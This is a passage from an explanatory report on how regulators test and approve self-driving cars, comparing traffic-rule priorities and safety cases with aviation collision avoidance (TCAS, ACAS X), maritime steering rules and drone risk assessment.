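The choice of benchmark can determine the result. Waymo's car did very well in Santa Monica when the company compared it with a model of an attentive driver. An assessor who began with how a careful person behaves near a school might have found the car's speed too high. An authority should therefore ask for evidence about careful behaviour even if the manufacturer offers only a comparison with a reference driver.

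Under the proposed guidance, a manufacturer that uses crash data instead must select and interpret them appropriately. These choices matter a lot, since Waymo's and the insurance institute's human benchmarks for San Francisco differ by a factor of five.

### Traffic rules and priorities

Under the draft GTR, an ADS "shall comply with traffic rules in accordance with the application of relevant law" wherever it operates. As the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes it, this clause has no exception for breaking a rule to prevent harm. The phrase "relevant law" may cover exceptions already in a traffic code, such as crossing a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle. It would be much harder to read the phrase as allowing exceptions that an engineer considers sensible but that are not in the law.

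Two other clauses require that the driving behaviour of the ADS not cause a collision and that, if a collision is unavoidable, the ADS aim to reduce its severity. The draft of Regulation 185 also requires the ADS to avoid unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under British proposals for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the car may still take part in traffic normally, for example by slowing for traffic lights or waiting at a turn, even if others have to adjust their speed.

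A car behind the double-parked truck could have trouble satisfying all of these duties. If it waits, it causes no collision and stays within the law, but after ten minutes the drivers behind it might reasonably call the delay a disruption. If it crosses the solid line while the road is empty, it ends the disruption but may break traffic law. The quoted clauses don't give either duty priority, so the manufacturer would have to choose and defend its choice in the safety case. These clauses come from drafts, which negotiators kept amending until June.

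A police officer could wave the car through, since traffic codes generally put an officer's signals above road markings. The car would then need to recognise the officer and understand the gesture. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) covers the duty to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents".

The draft GTR came close to setting one priority itself. Its requirements after a collision included "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", which puts staying still above clearing the lane. Under this rule, the Cruise robotaxi would have had to stay where it first stopped, even if it did not know where the woman was.

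The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that this seems to assume an officer will arrive at once, which isn't true in much of the United States. Regulators could meet this objection by adding another way to release the car, such as an inspection by a trained person.

The requirement to obey traffic law is also more demanding for an ADS than for driver assistance. The UN rules on driver assistance, as reproduced on EUR-Lex, recognise that full compliance may not be achievable because traffic rules are complex and vary between countries, and they rely on the driver to compensate. An ADS has to follow equally complex traffic rules without a driver to compensate.

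Regulators plan to address several of these problems in a second phase, with draft amendments due by January 2029. Their list, according to GlobalAutoRegs, includes priority vehicles and remote assistance, both of which played a part in Waymo's school bus violations. It also includes systems in which a single AI model handles the whole driving task. Japan has pointed out that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's mistakes or find their cause. It proposed identifying the main issues before deciding whether these systems need their own requirements.

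### The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and China

The EU already has binding rules, which specify more tests than the UN framework does. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires a certified safety management system and reports on cars in use. It also sets parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept handles them, according to EUR-Lex. Under the regulation, testers assess lane keeping, lane changes and collision avoidance on a track, and the response to national traffic rules on public roads. The regulation also puts protecting human life first, so EU law already sets the first rule in a priority order. An amendment in March 2026 lifted limits on vehicle numbers, so a mistake in one approval could now affect far more cars.

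To pass the self-driving test in the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle will have to be able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act counts a vehicle as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This is more realistic than requiring perfect compliance, since no fleet will obey every rule on every trip, but someone has to decide how many infractions are acceptable and whether illegally passing a school bus counts the same as crossing a line.

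The Act also requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. A small fleet that replaced bad drivers could meet the second aim without meeting the first. The statement could rank some traffic rules, but the Act doesn't require it to.

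In March 2026, the United States had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving, according to Sidley. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the existing federal safety standards, which the law requires to be objective. NHTSA can then investigate defects and oversee recalls, as it did with Waymo. Many of the standards were written when every car had a driver, so NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of them apply to new designs. The agency is also consulting on interim guidance for exemptions that would allow commercial deployment, according to a separate NHTSA notice.

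On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began consulting on new voluntary guidance, with comments open until 31 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy GTR 26 into its regulations, although American regulators may borrow ideas from it.

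China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. A Chinese research institute on road safety has developed a way to test whether an ADS obeys traffic law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) describes 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, which testers apply in simulation, on closed sites and on public roads. China was already using the results in a pilot project and expected them to inform future standards.

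Under this method, an automated driving system (ADS) has to follow the same traffic rules as a human driver. The 398 criteria give developers definite targets, and testers can record which ones a car fails. But the criteria form 79,003 pairs, and when the two in a pair conflict, testers need to know which one the car may fail.

### Fixed tests or safety cases

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the adoption of GTR 26 but wants American rules to set objective requirements that manufacturers can check themselves. It argues that nobody can currently measure what a competent and careful driver would achieve. Manufacturers also have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are enough. According to the alliance, no jurisdiction has the depth of expertise an authority would need to approve safety cases before cars go on the road. The draft GTR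 set no deadline for this review and no way to appeal.

These are serious problems, but the alliance's alternative is weak. It would rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure than the conduct of a careful driver. It also calls for objective test scenarios, while quoting NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards don't exist yet. Where the draft was specific, for example about the qualifications of people who run simulations, the alliance objected that it was too prescriptive. The alliance consistently wants regulators to judge results rather than procedures. But until regulators can measure results well, following this advice would leave them with little to check before a car goes on the road.

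Supporters of safety cases reply that detailed requirements could exclude good designs, an argument also made for UL 4600. AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, backed the draft's focus on performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, international associations of carmakers and suppliers praised the safety case approach for leaving room for innovation. These associations would benefit from that freedom, but developers do still disagree about basic design, which gives the argument some support.

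A fixed test also gives weak evidence about rare failures. Thirty clean runs are good evidence that a car doesn't fail one run in ten, but they barely help distinguish a car that fails once in 1,000 runs from one that fails once in 10,000. A manufacturer can also tune its software to a published test.

A simple test might have prevented the Tempe crash. If regulators had required Uber to show that its car could stop for a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk, the software would probably have failed. A test for stopping at school buses would probably not have revealed Waymo's defect before August 2025, because the release that caused it hadn't come out yet. Testers would have had to repeat the test on that release. The Cruise crash would have been the hardest to test for, because somebody would have had to think of a person trapped under the car.

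Software updates make approval difficult under either system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, model development and checks on changes, so they wouldn't have to reapprove every updated model. This would let companies correct mistakes quickly. But an update also introduced Waymo's school bus defect, so an audited process should at least include a fixed set of safety tests for each release.

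The alliance also warns that opponents in court may obtain safety cases. A company that expects this has a reason to leave out its doubts, which are what a reviewer most needs to see. The alliance asks for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in litigation. Some protection for frank analysis seems sensible, provided it doesn't also hide the facts of a crash from the person who was hurt.

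Regulators can use both fixed tests and safety cases, as the EU does. Fixed tests suit dangers that people already understand and can reproduce on a track. In a safety case, a company can cover rare failures and explain how it searched for unknown ones. A regulator could also use a track to test how a car handles a double-parked truck beside a solid line with no oncoming traffic, but it would first have to decide whether a car that crosses the line passes or fails.

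## Do aircraft, ships and drones give the same answer?

Aircraft and ship engineers had to choose between explicit rules and risk estimates long before anyone built self-driving cars. Airliners use agreed rules to coordinate with each other, but a newer system decides when to act by calculating risk. Ships follow international steering rules, which researchers find hard to turn into software. European authorities commonly approve drone flights through a risk assessment that contains few rules about how to fly.

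### How TCAS chooses an advisory

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If that fails, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) advises pilots to climb or descend. It never advises a turn. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, explain how it works. Once a second it sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply, usually with their altitude. Hand-written rules then take it through four steps:

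1. Extend both aircraft's present paths in straight lines and estimate when and how closely they will pass.
2. If a collision looks likely within 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, prepare an advisory.
3. Compare a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds, and choose the direction that leaves more separation.
4. In that direction, choose the smallest change in vertical speed that leaves enough separation.

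In one of Kuchar and Drumm's examples, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute and needs to pass at least 400 feet from another aircraft. Slowing the descent to 500 feet per minute is enough, so TCAS advises that. If the other aircraft were 100 feet higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 feet higher, the advisory would be "climb". This step is a priority order with a threshold. Separation comes first, but only up to 400 feet, and after that TCAS disturbs the flight as little as possible.

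If both aircraft have TCAS, they exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. If both systems select a climb at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its selection and the other reverses. This priority rule is arbitrary, but it works well because the aircraft only need to make opposite selections.

### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had the collision-avoidance system TCAS. A controller had told the Russian crew to descend, and before he finished speaking, TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller and the DHL crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. If both crews had given TCAS priority over the controller, the aircraft would probably have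 missed each other.

TCAS can reverse its advisories when a situation gets worse, but only the aircraft with the lower address, in this case the Russian jet, may start a reversal. The jet's software predicted enough separation until the last few seconds because it assumed that the crew was climbing as instructed. Kuchar and Drumm found that a reversal would probably have failed even if the DHL aircraft had had the lower address. Another rule, sensible in itself, was meant to prevent reversals just as two aircraft crossed in altitude. It blocked them whenever the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as these two were throughout.

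Pilots often did not respond to advisories as TCAS assumed they would. In eight months of radar data from the Boston area, only 13% of responses to climb advisories were as fast and strong as assumed. In 63% of cases pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction, sometimes probably because they could see the other aircraft. The European air navigation organisation Eurocontrol estimated that TCAS failing to reverse its advisory when a pilot did the opposite might cause a collision in Europe every four years.

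Engineers later changed the reversal rules, but *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) argued that making TCAS robust in general would take a fundamental redesign.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The redesign is called ACAS X. Its developers started with a statistical model of where each aircraft might be a second later, for every possible advisory and for no advisory. The model includes a wide range of pilot response delays. The developers then assigned a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

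A computer starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For each combination of positions and speeds, it finds the action with the lowest expected cost, using the costs already calculated for the following moment, and stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation every second and looks up the best action in the table. The 2012 version of the table took about ten minutes to calculate and filled about 300 megabytes.

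Suppose, with invented figures, that ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a near collision and 10 to an advisory. If an advisory would cut the chance of a near collision from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 50 without the advisory and 20 with it, so ACAS X issues it. If the advisory would cut the chance from 0.05% to 0.01%, the expected penalty is 5 without it and 11 with it, so ACAS X waits. A system that ranked avoiding near collisions strictly above everything else would issue the advisory in both cases.

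The calculation also showed that when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to delay an advisory briefly and see which one ends up higher. This tactic surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. It avoids some unnecessary advisories and some that would later have to be reversed.

Unnecessary advisories were a major reason for the change. Kuchar and Drumm counted about one advisory per 116 flight hours around Boston, while jets worldwide had about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. Most advisories therefore concern aircraft that would have passed safely anyway, and pilots may stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. FlightGlobal reports that TCAS would issue too many unnecessary alerts if aircraft flew closer together, as planners in Europe and the United States want. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland,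 Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) adds that the TCAS logic is hard to modify and doesn't easily accept new kinds of sensor data.

In simulations, aircraft with TCAS had about 9.0% of the near-collision risk they would have had with no such system, and aircraft with ACAS X had about 4.8%. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, and 56% fewer among aircraft that were deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically. But ACAS X issued more advisories than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways (10,363 versus 7,580), because the developers hadn't included such approaches in the model.

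These are the developers' own results for an early version. The runway result is good evidence that an optimised table can perform poorly in situations its model leaves out, much as a written list of rules can. The table is easier to repair, however, because engineers can improve the model and calculate a new table without rewriting the code.

The hand-written rules are still in use. ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, keeps the TCAS method of coordination, including the tie-break by address, because it has to work with aircraft that still carry TCAS. A European Commission regulation (2025) requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to have either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa.

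### What formal verification found in ACAS X

The table is too large to check by reading, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out a safe region for each advisory (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). If the other aircraft is in that region and the pilot follows the advisory, the two aircraft can't come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They proved this with a theorem prover, then compared the safe regions with the table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points.

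With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the table's advisory failed this test at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, even though a provably safe advisory existed at each of them. The other 97.7% can't all be counted as safe, because they include positions where no advisory passed the test. The failure rate may also be higher than 2.3%. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) limited the same kind of check to the roughly 196 billion points where no advisory was already in force, and again found about 15 billion failures, or nearly 8%.

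Many of these failures are harmless because ACAS X can correct its advisory a second or two later. Allowing for this reduced the number to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply pilots were assumed to respond.

Some failures were clearly mistakes. In one case from the 2015 paper, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate. If both continue, they will be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass. The table's advisory was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed it at once would level off and pass the other aircraft with 67 feet of vertical separation. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would pass. The developers, who had also found similar behaviour in simulation, began improving the estimate.

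The proof assumes perfect sensors and another aircraft that neither turns nor changes its vertical speed. The comparison covers only the grid points, although ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes the restriction on the other aircraft's motion. It models the encounter as a game between two independent pilots and proves that, under stated conditions, one of them can always avoid a collision.

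Safe regions are explicit rules, and here they were useful for checking decisions made by a risk calculation. Jeannin and colleagues also proposed using them in flight, to replace any advisory outside the safe regions when a safe one is available. The checker that can overrule a car's planner works the same way.

### Steering rules for ships

Ships follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which date from 1972. When the paths of two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its right must give way. The other ship must hold its course and speed ("stand on"). If they meet head-on, both turn right. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one it overtakes.

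Rule 18 ranks vessels by type. A power-driven ship gives way to a sailing vessel, both give way to a vessel engaged in fishing, and all three give way to a vessel that can't manoeuvre properly. The overtaking rule overrides this ranking, so a sailing boat that overtakes a cargo ship has to keep clear of it. Rule 2 lets a ship depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

This is already close to a rulebook, but it has few numbers. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the 41 rules were written for human seafarers and lack measurable quantities for deciding whether a ship has complied. For example, a ship must act in ample time and with due regard to "good seamanship", meaning roughly what a competent sailor would do.

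Researchers have replaced such phrases with deadlines. In simplified notation, the duty to give way in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) is

G ( encounter ⇒ F₁ (manoeuvre) ∧ F₂ (no longer on a collision course) )

G again means "at every moment", and F₁ and F₂ each mean "at some moment within a set time window". So whenever an encounter persists, the ship must make its manoeuvre within one window and be off the collision course within another.

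Somebody has to choose the length of these windows, as with the grace period for a car's following distance. If two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, setting the deadline one minute later lets them get about 930 metres closer before they turn. Good seamanship is harder to express than "ample time" because it also covers what a sailor does when the rules don't fit the situation.

A ship's duties can easily conflict when more than two ships meet, because the COLREGs' rules for such encounters are always written for two vessels, as *Staying on Spec* (2026) points out. Suppose one ship is approaching from the left and another from the right, both on a collision course with an autonomous ship. The autonomous ship must hold its course and speed for the ship on its left and give way to the ship on its right. It can't do both, and the steering rules don't rank one duty above the other. Ten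 ships in an area form 45 pairs, each of which might create such duties.

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) arranges the legal requirements in a rulebook and adds a formal emergency rule. This gives software a way to resolve conflicts, but engineers have to define when an emergency begins. A ship that applies the emergency rule too early abandons the course that others expect it to hold, but if it waits too long, it may have no room left to turn.

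### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO (2026) describes it as a goal-based framework for building, operating and certifying autonomous ships to safety standards equivalent to those for conventional ships. Somebody has to decide which ships and voyages to compare, as with the human benchmark for cars.

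Under the code, the ship's master always has overall responsibility, even when not on board (PortCalls, *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*, 2026). A person therefore remains answerable for seamanship, which is hard to formalise, but a master on shore depends on the ship's sensors and radio link.

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable for a mandatory code. A working group will plan a period for gathering experience, starting in December 2026. Work on the code will follow in 2028. IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

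### One drone flight through SORA

European authorities assess many drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from an international group of aviation authorities. It covers the planned operation, including the area, the aircraft and the operator's precautions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added SORA version 2.5 to its guidance through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

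Suppose a company wants to inspect power lines with a drone that is 2 metres across and flies at 20 metres per second, below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace. The company first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. A parachute that meets the required standard lowers this class by one. The company then finds the air risk class, from *a* to *d*, which reflects how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft. The two classes together determine the assurance level, from I to VI.

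| | Over farmland | Over a town |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | 30 | 3,000 |
| Ground risk class | 4 | 6 |
| Ground risk class with parachute | 3 | 5 |
| Air risk class | *b* | *c* |
| Assurance level | II | IV |

The assurance level determines which safety objectives the operator must meet and how strong the evidence must be, according to monotox's *Ticket 095*, the notes of a software project for drone operators. The objectives cover matters such as maintenance, crew training and the drone's design. The operator must also show that the drone will stay inside its planned area, because more people may live just outside that area.

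The ground risk class rises by one at each population density limit, and each limit is ten times the last. The parachute therefore lowers the class by as much as flying where a tenth as many people live. Without the parachute, the farmland flight would need level III and the town flight level V.

In SORA, the ground and air risk classes in effect each set a minimum level, and the stricter one applies. Over the town, air risk class *c* requires at least level IV, so a second precaution for people on the ground wouldn't lower the level any further. The operator can't offset danger to other aircraft with extra safety for people below. A quantitative risk norm prevents the same kind of offsetting for cars.

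But the assurance level doesn't determine where the drone should land if a motor fails over the town and the drone can reach only a busy road or a school roof. The operator has to rank those landing places in its emergency procedures.

### Where the comparison with roads breaks down

In these examples, explicit rules work best when two vehicles have to make matching choices. Either aircraft could climb, and ships meeting head-on could all turn left, as long as everyone followed the same convention. Two vehicles are usually involved, both follow the same rules, and each can tell where the other is. The COLREGs are much less clear when a third ship is involved.

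Road traffic also has conventions, such as driving on one side of the road and stopping at red lights. But a car can't exchange messages with a cyclist about who should go first, and a busy junction may have a dozen people on it. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, such as some gliders. Aviation authorities limit this problem by requiring altitude-reporting transponders near large airports and above 10,000 feet, but no city could require every pedestrian to carry a transponder.

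Risk assessment works well when behaviour varies but engineers can measure how much. The developers of ACAS X had recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters, a precise definition of a near collision and only 16 possible vertical advisories. A car has far more possible actions, and its designers have to weigh several kinds of harm against each other. They therefore have to set many more numerical penalties, and much of the evidence for those penalties is weaker.

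SORA relies on the operator being free to fly where there are fewer people. A robotaxi company has some of this freedom. For example, it could keep its cars away from schools when children arrive and leave. But it can't avoid people altogether, because its passengers live and work among them.

TCAS and ACAS X also have a much narrower job than a self-driving car. They act only when another aircraft comes too close, so they never have to decide whether to break a rule just to make progress. An airliner can't stop in the air, so the designers of TCAS never had to decide how long it should wait. Rule 2 of the COLREGs lets a ship depart from the rules only to avoid immediate danger. A similar exception in traffic law wouldn't let a car cross a solid line to pass a double-parked truck, because waiting behind the truck isn't an immediate danger.
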